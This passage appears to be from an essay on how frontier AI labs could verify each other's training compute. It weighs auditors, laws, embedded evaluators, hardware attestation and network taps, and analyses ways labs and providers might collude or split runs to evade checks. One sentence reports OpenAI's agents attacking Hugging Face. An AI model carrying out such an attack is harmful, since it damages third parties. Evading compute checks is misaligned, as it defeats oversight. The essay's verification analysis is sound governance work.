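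| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 | Nova and Ergo | Ernst & Young |

Both labs have raised large sums since then, so the percentages have probably changed. Court documents showed that Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights. This limits Google's control, but Google still profits when Anthropic's value rises.

Google's Gemini models compete directly with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have been less successful with their own models but are still trying. Microsoft announced its first large MAI model in August 2025 and said it had trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, half as many chips as A rents in the example. Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

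Microsoft's bias would depend on which lab its statement was about, because it appears to have much more money at stake in OpenAI than in Anthropic. If the statement was about OpenAI, Microsoft would have a strong reason to protect that lab. If the statement was about Anthropic and written for OpenAI, a false reassurance would harm OpenAI, and with it Microsoft's larger investment.

### Comparing the possible auditors

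| Candidate | Independence from H | Relevant skills | Access | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firm | Doubtful if H chooses and pays it | Inventories, bills and sampling | By contract | Strong |
| FedRAMP assessor | Also doubtful, despite stricter rules on past advice | Cloud systems and security | By contract | Depends on government demand |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Better if it takes no fees, but it may be close to the labs | AI models and how labs train them | By invitation | Depends on donors |
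| Government inspector | Good if politicians don't interfere | Would need to hire specialists | By law, if lawmakers grant it | Depends on budgets |

The large accounting firms are the only candidates that could easily send staff to dozens of data centers every quarter. But Ernst & Young audits the accounts of Amazon and Google's parent company, and Deloitte audits Microsoft's. A firm that already audits H knows how many chips H has bought, which would save time. It also earns tens of millions of dollars a year from a client of that size and would risk losing that income by embarrassing H.

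The other two members of the Big Four, PwC and KPMG, have commercial ties to the industry. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and KPMG announced a $2 billion expansion of its alliance with Microsoft in 2023. If B wanted an auditor for a statement by Microsoft about OpenAI, all four firms would have ties to one of the two companies. Deloitte audits Microsoft, PwC sells OpenAI's product, and KPMG and Ernst & Young have alliances with Microsoft. B would have to decide which tie worried it least or accept a smaller firm.

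FedRAMP's assessors have to be accredited, and they understand cloud systems better than most accountants do. But they usually test security, and would have less experience than accountants in giving an opinion on a quantity, such as the amount of compute used. Many also depend on a few big providers for work.

The best-known nonprofit candidate is METR, which evaluates the most advanced AI models. It has the technical knowledge to question a lab's explanation of its training runs. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so its finances look fairly secure. But it has far too few people to count chips around the world.

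*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay by Gyges (2026), argues that METR isn't independent enough either. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules. These ties matter less in an audit of H than in an audit of Anthropic, unless H's statement is also about Anthropic.

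METR also accepts free use of the companies' models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. That is less than 1 percent of METR's new commitments, so METR could probably afford to lose the credits, but losing access to the companies would be much worse.

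A compute auditor would also have to protect the secrets of A, H and H's other customers. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, but an auditor with H's customer list would be a more attractive target than METR.

A law could give government inspectors the right to enter H's buildings and demand its records. US bank examiners already have such powers, but they aren't always enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its examiners had identified many of the bank's problems but failed to make the bank fix them. A foreign lab might also distrust American inspectors, especially if the US government wanted American labs to outcompete foreign ones.

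The best choice for now is probably a large accounting firm that doesn't audit H's accounts, working with engineers from outside the firm. The accountants could count chips and test bills while the engineers checked how H estimates utilization. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team it examines. For H, those roles would include billing, networking and running data centers, which few evaluators of AI models know much about.

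### What the White House accord requires

The accord that Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 is the broadest commitment to outside audits so far. According to Mascellino, each company should have four layers of oversight: controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

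Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but that neither company signed. Google is therefore the only one of the three big cloud companies that has promised to hire an auditor under the accord.

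The original text had no deadlines or penalties. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. There is still no date for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

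None of the four layers covers compute. An auditor could confirm that A monitors its models for dangerous abilities without learning how many chips A used to train them. The published commitments don't give one company a right to read another's audit, although Trump told reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

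The accord could still help A and B. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so A and B could propose criteria for compute statements at those meetings. They would have to persuade Amazon and Microsoft separately.

### What the new state laws cover

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the requirements. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organization, such as for a conflict of interest or false statements in an audit report.

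The law covers audits of the AI system or model controls needed to comply with state law. It doesn't mention compute, and H's statement about A's chip-hours probably wouldn't qualify. An audit of A might come closer to qualifying if A put its compute disclosures in its SB 53 safety framework, as Dean and Larsen suggest.

SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates to the companies they assess but bars fees that depend on the results. This would prevent H from paying a bonus for a clean report, but H could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year, which was the main worry in Gujarat.

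Under the law, a verifier that removes secrets from its annual report to the state must describe and justify what it removed, and keep the complete version for five years. The same rule would be useful in a compute audit, because an investigator could go back to the original evidence if someone later accused A of cheating.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. BSA, a software industry group that opposed the bill, called California's approach premature because the state has no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the covered audits after that date (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*).

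Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The advocacy group says the law covers safety plans, catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, so an auditor would have reason to visit A but not to count the chips at H.

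### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has come closest to an outside examination of a lab's compute. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to verify its total compute or find undisclosed chips.

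In October, Anthropic announced a longer arrangement that gives six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information the company can't share publicly.

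Anthropic has already used its right to redact to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on evidence it couldn't show.

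B could accept such a report more easily than the public can. If A and B had agreed on the limit and the criteria, B would mainly need to know whether A had stayed within them, and METR could tell B that without publishing A's chip-hours. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and under the same terms A could redact a finding that it had exceeded the limit. A and B's agreement would need to exempt that finding from redaction.

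METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is encouraging, although critics worry about auditors who spend longer inside a company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside a company's employees was a "recipe for cultural capture".

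In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Their ability to check a compute limit would depend on the agreed scope. Delays would also be a problem for B, because A could finish another training run while B waited.

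### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The labs could try the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, including assigning auditors at random, paying them from pooled fees and repeating their measurements. Some of these changes would work better than others at a hyperscaler that builds its own models.

The simplest change is for the labs to appoint the auditor together. H could then no longer replace an auditor for being strict. With five labs, they might require four votes, so that A alone couldn't block a good candidate. This protects B from H and from A, but if most of the labs were secretly over the limit, they might agree on an auditor who never found anything. One solution is to give an outside body, such as a government agency, a veto over the choice.

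H would still have to give the auditor access. To make sure that A hadn't used other chips, the auditor would have to see how many chips H used for its own models, and H would worry about an auditor that its competitors had chosen. The contract would therefore have to forbid the auditor from telling the labs anything about H's own work unless it affected the audit's result.

The labs could also pay from a shared pool, at a price set in advance. Suppose auditing each of three providers costs $5 million a quarter. The total is $15 million, or $3 million for each of the five labs, which is less than 1 percent of what A pays H in the same period. So the cost of a good audit is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A flat fee could tempt an auditor to do as little as possible, so the labs should also check its work.

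Random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, because so few firms could do the job. If only two qualified, H could guess the next auditor half the time, and both firms would want to stay on good terms with it for other work. South Korea has tried a different approach for financial audits. Many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, and then a regulator chooses for the next three. Each auditor knows that another firm, one the client didn't choose, will later look at the same accounts.

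Rotation has a similar benefit. American law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to change after five years, while EU law generally requires a change of firm after ten. But Gujarat's three-year limit on repeat business didn't keep its auditors honest. At H, each new firm would also need time to understand the meters and might have to trust its predecessor's count of the chips. Changing firms every three or four years might be a reasonable compromise.

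Having another firm repeat some of the auditor's checks would probably do more to keep the auditor honest. Suppose the auditor claims to have inspected 100 chips but invented 10 of the results. If the second firm inspected a random 20 of the 100, it would have about a 90 percent chance of checking at least one invented result. It might not recognize every invented result it checked, because an auditor who guesses that a chip is where H's list puts it will usually be right. The second firm could also ask for evidence that the auditor could have collected only on site, such as photographs of the serial numbers.

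A second firm would be much less useful if H had forged its records. Nobody can measure January's utilization again in April, so both firms would read the same log and could make the same mistake. Some repeat checks should therefore happen during the quarter, on live systems and without warning.

Joint appointment, a shared pool and repeat checks would together remove most of H's influence over the auditor, but H would still control the evidence.

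### Could B sue the auditor?

An auditor might also be more careful if B could make it pay for a negligent report. In the United States, whether B could do so would depend heavily on state law and on how the parties wrote the contract.

New York's courts have been reluctant to let outsiders sue auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche had approved the accounts of a rubber importer that was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 copies of its report and knew that lenders would read it, but not that Ultramares would be one of them. The state's highest court rejected Ultramares's negligence claim because one careless mistake could otherwise make accountants liable to an unlimited number of strangers. It allowed a fraud claim to go ahead.

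The same court later set out when an outsider can sue an accountant for negligence. Under *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the accountant must have known that the report was for a particular purpose and that a known party intended to rely on it. The accountant must also have done something that links it to that party and shows it understood that the party would rely on the report. In 1992, the court decided that one phone call from a lender to an auditor was not enough.

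California's rule makes it somewhat easier for outsiders to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that only a client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, but that people the auditor meant to influence can sue over false statements it had no reasonable grounds to believe. Many other states follow a similar rule.

B would have a weak case if it had relied on H's ordinary SOC 2 report, because that report is restricted to certain readers and B may not be one of them. Accounting firms also often make outside readers sign a letter accepting that the firm owes them nothing.

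A restriction on who may use the report can help B if it names B. The example report on A's compute was for A, B and H only, so the auditor could hardly deny knowing who would rely on it. If the auditor had also met B to discuss the criteria, B could probably show the link that New York requires. B's position would be even stronger if the labs had hired the auditor, because B could then sue as a client for breach of contract.

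B would still have to prove that the auditor had been careless. An auditor that did all the proper tests but missed a well-hidden account would have a good defense, since it promised only reasonable assurance. B would also need the auditor's files, which contain secrets about A, H and H's other customers, all of whom might ask the court to limit what B could see.

B would also find it hard to prove how much it lost. It might argue that it delayed a model by three months because it believed A was keeping the agreement, but nobody knows exactly what an unreleased model would have earned. The audit contract might also cap the auditor's liability. If the cap were twice a $5 million fee, B could recover at most $10 million, and a three-month delay could cost a leading lab far more than that.

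B would probably do better to seek most of its compensation from A. Their agreement could set a fixed payment for exceeding the limit, so that B wouldn't have to prove its loss. H could accept a similar penalty for signing a false statement. An auditor would probably refuse to guarantee the result, but it could accept a higher cap on its liability for negligence for a higher fee.

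## Where does the comparison with SOC 2 fail?

Accountants designed SOC 2 reports for customers who want the service they buy to be sound, so even a careful, independent auditor would be adapting them to a different purpose. B buys nothing from H under this arrangement and wants to find out whether H's customer is cheating.

### The customer has no reason to complain

An ordinary customer can often notice when H's controls fail. If H overcharges a bank or lets a stranger into its account, the bank will probably complain, whatever the auditor concluded. In a compute audit, the customer is A. A would object if H overstated its compute use, but has no reason to object if H leaves out 5,000 of A's chips. That omission would harm B, which can't see A's account.

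Complaints would therefore correct only overstatements. Suppose H makes honest mistakes that leave half of its draft statements 2,000 chips too high and half 2,000 too low. If the labs get every overstatement corrected but don't report the understatements, the final statements will be 1,000 chips too low on average.

A contract can solve part of this problem by naming B as a reader of the report and letting B send the auditor questions before the work begins, for example about a subsidiary in A's public filings.

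If A also received statements about B, A would have a reason to want strict criteria, because the same criteria would apply to its rival. But A would still prefer a lenient audit of itself, so this would help more when the labs write the rules than when the auditor applies them. Looking mainly for missing chips could remove much of the bias, but an auditor who visits four times a year can't fully replace a customer who uses the service every day and wants to find its faults.

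### H and A could lie together

H sells to A and may own part of it, so both companies might gain from a statement that understates A's compute use. Heim and colleagues thought that a provider and an AI developer with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

Collusion can lead an auditor who has done everything properly to accept false evidence, according to the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a US standard on fraud in audits of company accounts. An outside company working with management might send the auditor a false confirmation. Auditors rarely check whether documents are authentic and are not experts in doing so, and they may never learn of a side agreement that changes a contract. This standard would not govern an audit of H's compute statement, but the auditor would face the same difficulty.

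Collusion would defeat some of the most useful checks. An auditor can compare A's log of its jobs with H's bills, but they will match if A and H have agreed on the same false number. Counting chips would not necessarily help either, because every chip could be in its building and on H's list, but with the wrong user recorded. In the earlier example, H used 330 million chip-hours for its own models. If a tenth of that was really A's, A had the equivalent of another 15,300 chips for 90 days, which at 34 percent utilization would raise its total from 0.78 × 10^26 to about 1.18 × 10^26 operations.

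The auditor's best response is to seek evidence from people who have no part in the lie. The PCAOB standard suggests making surprise visits, talking to customers and suppliers as well as getting written confirmations, and asking customers to confirm that they have no side agreements. Asking A for that confirmation would be nearly useless. Interviewing the engineers who build H's own models might be more productive, since they should know roughly how many chips they had.

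An employee might also report the fraud. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the fraud and how loyal they are. If ten people know and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With 30 people, it is 79 percent. These figures are probably too high for a real conspiracy, whose leaders would choose people they trusted. But A's engineers would also know how large their training run was, so the leaders might not be able to keep the group small.

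Much of the risk would remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance. At the third level, several auditors have full access for years and are paid by someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues think such an audit could detect undisclosed major training runs if it included adequate compute accounting, but could not detect extremely sophisticated deception by several colluding parties. They consider this level very difficult to reach today. The fourth level is meant to withstand determined cheating, partly through hardware attestation, and they think it is infeasible for now.

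### A training run can end before the report arrives

A Type 2 report often covers six to twelve months, and the provider needs more time after that to finish it. The management of ANS signed its assertion for the year to July 31, 2025 on October 13, 74 days after the year ended. A shorter period doesn't guarantee a faster report. The travel company ATPI's report (2025) covered only December 2024 to February 2025, but its management signed 82 days after that period ended. The software company ContractPodAI (2024) signed a week after its year ended.

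Such delays matter little to a customer who wants to know whether H is generally well run, but they matter a great deal to B because a frontier training run typically lasts about 100 days, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026).

Suppose A starts a run on January 1 and keeps its 30,000 chips for as long as it needs them. At 40 percent utilization, it passes 10^26 operations on April 8. The table shows when B would receive the first report that covers that date:

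| Reporting period | Time to finish the report | B receives it | Delay after A passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 74 days | March 15 of the next year | 341 days |
| Quarter | 74 days | September 12 | 157 days |
| Month | 7 days | May 7 | 29 days |

Quarterly reports can also miss a training run that exceeds the limit if the run spans two quarters. A would perform about 0.92 × 10^26 operations by March 31. If it ended the run in mid-April at 1.1 × 10^26, neither quarter's total for the run would exceed the limit. The criteria therefore need to require a running total for each training run, which H can produce only if it can tell where one run ends and the next begins.

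The existing proposal closest to a compute statement is also too slow. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that cloud providers calculate the total FLOP each large customer used and report it twice a year to the US export control agency or accredited auditors. If the agency ever capped how much compute foreign providers could sell to certain customers, it could use the reports to enforce the cap. Reporting every six months may be soon enough for that purpose, but in the example, the first reporting period would end 83 days after A passed the limit.

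Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things more often the faster they change. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine a training run when it happens, and leave the fastest-changing systems to automated monitoring. In the same way, H could send B an automated reading every month and have the auditor test those readings every quarter. By February 7, B would know that A had performed 0.32 × 10^26 operations in January and could reach the limit in early April. H could also alert B when A reached 80 percent of the limit, about 19 days before A passed it.

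This would remove most of the delay if the readings were honest. If H or A falsified them, B might not find out until the quarterly audit, and by then A could have a finished model. A penalty could make A regret training the model, but B would still face a stronger competitor.

### One provider sees only part of a lab's compute

A SOC 2 report on H is useful to H's customers even if it covers no other provider, because each customer wants to know about the service it buys. But B wants to know about all of A's training, and A can split that training among providers so that each one truthfully reports an amount below the limit. Lowering each provider's threshold to half the limit would not solve this, because A could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers, with 0.4 × 10^26 at each.

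Heim and colleagues were fairly optimistic about this problem in 2024. They argued that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a lab that wanted to stay under a threshold set just above current models would have to spread its run over more than ten providers. Few companies can supply that much compute. But the argument depends on the tenfold jump, because a lab that wants to exceed the limit by 20 percent needs only two providers.

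The best fix is for one lead auditor to add up A's use at every provider. Avellar and Grunewald think the audits they propose would probably need something similar, a platform where cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Under Seferis and Fist's plan, providers would check who their customers are and report large jobs to one central body, using identifiers instead of customers' names. Seferis and Fist think this would probably detect split runs, because fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.

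To add the figures correctly, the auditor would need every provider to use the same criteria and dates, convert different chips into the same unit, and recognize A's subsidiaries as part of A. The auditor would also have to add up the errors. Suppose each of three providers estimates that A performed 0.31 × 10^26 operations, with a possible error of 9 percent. The total is 0.93 × 10^26, but it could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.01 × 10^26 if all three are wrong in the same direction, so the auditor couldn't quite rule out a violation. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the providers might all use the same faulty method to estimate utilization.

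A pooled total also includes work that isn't training. If A runs 100,000 chips at 34 percent utilization for 90 days, they perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, even if most of the chips are serving customers. The auditor would need each provider to separate training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) makes the same point about Seferis and Fist's plan, which would fail if customers could disguise their training from each provider.

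A's own data centers would need a separate examination. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data center operators keep a register of their workloads and account for enough chip-hours to rule out a large training run, which is more realistic than accounting for every chip-hour. But in A's own data centers, the auditor would have no records from a separate provider to check the register against.

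The auditor must also look for compute that nobody has mentioned, and A's payments would be a good place to start. A has to pay for most of the compute it uses, so an auditor with access to its bank records could find a provider that A had left off its list. The auditor could still miss compute that another company paid for or gave to A for free. If A's known total were 0.78 × 10^26 operations, only about 8,400 more chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization would bring it to the limit. Pooling would make it much harder to hide a large run at the main providers, but one missing provider could still make the total wrong.

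### Totals that give away a rival's plans

An organization that publishes figures about its customers can usually hide each customer's figures in a large total. This doesn't work for a cloud provider that has only two or three frontier labs as customers.

Suppose A and B are the only two, and H publishes the number of chips that its frontier customers rent. B can subtract its own:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
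|---|---|---|
| H's published total | 75,000 | 105,000 |
| B's own chips | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| A's chips, by subtraction | 30,000 | 60,000 |

B now knows that A has doubled its capacity at H and may be preparing a much larger model. A third customer, C, would give A some protection, because B could work out only the total for A and C. But if C had announced the size of its own cluster, B could subtract that too. B and C could also share their figures and calculate A's exactly.

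H should therefore publish no totals, and the auditor should tell B as little as possible. Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could be limited to a yes or no answer.

Even yes or no answers can reveal a lot if B can choose the questions. If B knows that A's total for a quarter is between zero and 1.6 × 10^26, asking whether it is below 0.8 × 10^26 cuts the range in half. Four such questions would leave a range only 0.1 × 10^26 wide. The labs should therefore fix the threshold in advance and allow one answer per period.

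Heim and colleagues suggested that providers might report to the US government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would reveal even less about a lab that complied. But if B heard nothing, it couldn't tell whether A had passed the audit or nobody had done one, so a regular answer would be better.

The auditor would still know every lab's figures, and Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies may worry about information spreading through a shared auditor. They point to the "clean teams" used in merger negotiations, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The people who audit A could similarly agree not to advise any lab for a few years. H would also need A's consent to share confidential billing data, and the providers would have to respect antitrust law. A US law requiring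 such reports could face privacy and free-speech challenges, although *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, considers compulsory disclosure of routine compute data likely to be permissible under the First Amendment.

With these precautions, B would learn little more than it needed. But the monthly readings, which would have given B early warning, would have to go to the auditor instead. The labs would have to choose how much secrecy to give up for faster and more convincing evidence.

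### When a bad report could end the agreement

A bad SOC 2 report would probably hurt H gradually. Some customers may leave, others will ask questions, and H can fix the problem before the next report. But a bad compute report could lead B to abandon the agreement within days, and the other labs might follow because none would want to be the last to resume training.

High stakes make dishonesty more likely. The PCAOB standard notes that "even otherwise honest individuals can commit fraud" under enough pressure. This refers to employees of the company under audit, so it applies most directly to the staff at H who prepare the statement. The auditor could feel similar pressure to treat a serious problem as a minor one, especially if several governments or a whole industry had praised the agreement.

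An honest auditor would also sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose five labs each receive a compute statement every quarter, and each of the 20 statements a year has an independent 2 percent chance of leading to a false accusation. The chance of at least one false accusation is 33 percent in a year (1 − 0.98^20) and 70 percent over three years. If every accusation ended the agreement, it probably wouldn't last three years even if all the labs complied.

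The labs can reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on smaller responses. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors first ask for an explanation. They can then investigate a particular site or group of employees, use more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demand that the suspected party turn off some of its chips during the investigation. The parties could also impose part of a penalty while the evidence is still uncertain, which would discourage a lab from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove.

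If an investigation cleared 90 percent of the false accusations, the chance that one survived in a given year would fall from 33 percent to about 4 percent. The auditor would also find it easier to report a problem if the immediate result were a list of questions for A and H. Some pressure would remain at the last step, because everyone would know that a confirmed violation might end the agreement.

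A slower response also gives a cheating lab more time. If A had two weeks to explain itself and the investigation took another six, its 30,000 chips could perform about 0.57 × 10^26 more operations at 40 percent utilization before it faced any penalty. B might therefore want A to stop its largest jobs when the investigation began. If all the chips stood idle, A would lose about $3.6 million a day in rent at $5 per chip-hour, or $151 million over six weeks, and its models would be delayed. An innocent lab would resist paying that much for an auditor's mistake, so the labs could agree to repay the rent from a shared fund if the investigation cleared A.

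## Can evidence from the hardware reduce the trust required?

An auditor who reads H's logs must trust H's staff to have kept them honestly. If H and A lie together, the auditor may have no honest record to check the logs against. Engineers have therefore proposed taking evidence directly from the chips and cables, so that B would have to trust fewer people.

### How a chip signs a report about its software

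Suppose B's auditor wants to know what one of A's chips is running. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how hardware attestation could help. The process has four steps:

1. The maker builds a secret key into the chip. Every chip has a different key.
2. When the machine starts, it measures each piece of software as it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short code calculated from the software. Changing a single line of the software would change the hash.
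3. The chip puts the measurement in a report, along with details of its hardware, and signs the report with a key that the maker has certified as belonging to that chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the software that A said it would run.

Without the certificate, the auditor would know only that somebody's key had signed the report. Nvidia's H100 can sign its own report, which the auditor can check together with one from the server's main processor.

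Many processors can also create a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine that protects its memory from the rest, usually by encryption. H could operate such a machine without being able to read A's data, which would appeal to A because H is a competitor. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on AI verification, describes current TEEs as typically unsuitable for large-scale training.

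### What the signature leaves out

A valid report is good evidence that a genuine chip started up with the stated software. If 30,000 chips each sign one, B knows that A has at least 30,000 chips. But B needs to know that A has at most that many, and the reports can't rule out extra chips because a chip sends a report only when someone requests it. Hardware attestation therefore can't replace the auditor's count of H's chips.

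The measurement also doesn't show how much training took place. It identifies the software that A loaded, which A could run for an hour or for 90 days. A could load a program that counts its own operations and reports the total, but then someone would have to read its code to check that it counts correctly.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a new secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computing had gone into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model. This could solve the problem of split training runs. If A did 0.6 × 10^26 operations at H and then another 0.6 × 10^26 elsewhere, the second provider would receive the model with a receipt for the first half, as long as both providers had the new processors.

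Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who propose a competing method in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimated that custom verification chips would take six to ten years. Their estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, which explains some of the difference.

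### Recording traffic without revealing it

Another approach uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that uses taps to check what AI chips are doing. The intended users are rival governments, so Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. The system would therefore also have to work if H and A colluded.

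For A's chips at H, it might work like this:

1. Taps copy all the traffic between A's chips and the outside world, and turn each small batch into a hash.
2. B's auditor receives only the hashes, which don't reveal the traffic. A gets a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can recalculate the hashes and check that the taps aren't leaking anything else.
3. A keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part of it was, such as an answer to a customer's question.
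4. Weeks or months later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random, and A must supply the traffic behind them. If A has lost or changed it, A fails the check.
5. The traffic goes into a sealed group of computers inside H's data center, which repeat the jobs that A says it ran and check that they get the same results.

Neither side has to trust all the sealed computers. Cankaya recommends at least three separate sets: one that A's side trusts, one that B's side trusts and one that a third party trusts. The sets release an answer only if all their results match, and the answer can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

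The auditor would need to check only a small part of the traffic. As in the random checks of H's chips, a sample of about 300 records would probably reveal a problem that affected 1 percent of them. The same sample size would work for a small data center or a huge one, so sampling takes much less effort than repeating all of A's work.

The method suits inference better than training. Customers' questions and the model's answers cross the edge of the data center, where a tap can record them, but most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster. Taps at the edge could still make secret training less useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap of this kind, meant to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. A could train a hidden model but would have trouble moving it to another site. If A used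 it to answer customers from the same cluster, the answers wouldn't match those of the model A had declared.

To check the training itself, the auditor would probably need taps on the cables inside the cluster. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026), these taps would take longer to introduce than taps at the cluster's edge. They would also have to handle far more data, so they might record only random samples.

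### How the assumptions differ from an audit's

Taps would replace some of the trust in the companies' own records with trust in physical security:

| | Audit of H's records | Taps and hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the record | H's billing and monitoring software | Devices that both sides can check |
| Changing the record later | Possible if H also changes everything that contradicts it | The hashes would no longer match |
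| If H and A collude | They can agree on the same false numbers | They would have to get data past the taps or tamper with them |
| What B must trust | The auditor, and at least some of H's staff and meters | The installation, the guards and the computers on B's side |
| Readiness | Auditors could start with existing methods | Engineers are still building early versions |

Hashes would be particularly useful for repeat checks. A second auditor could ask A in April for January's traffic and rerun the jobs, and the hashes would keep H and A from substituting made-up traffic.

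However, the system depends on data having no other way in or out. A hidden transmitter or an extra cable could carry data past the taps, and the hashes would still match. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such leaks below about 1,000 bits a second than to stop them completely. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, so even an imperfect barrier would stop A from moving a large model this way.

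Cankaya's design has two parties, but this case has three, A, B and H. H runs the building and competes with A, so A wouldn't want H to store readable copies of A's traffic. If A kept the only readable copy, the labs' agreement would have to penalize A whenever part of that copy was missing.

### Proving training without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let A convince B that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, A could prove that a training run stayed under 10^26 operations while keeping its model, data and methods secret, even from B's computers.

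However, producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. The proof system zkLLM needed 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) once. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for a model of that size. A frontier training run can involve millions of steps on a much larger model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

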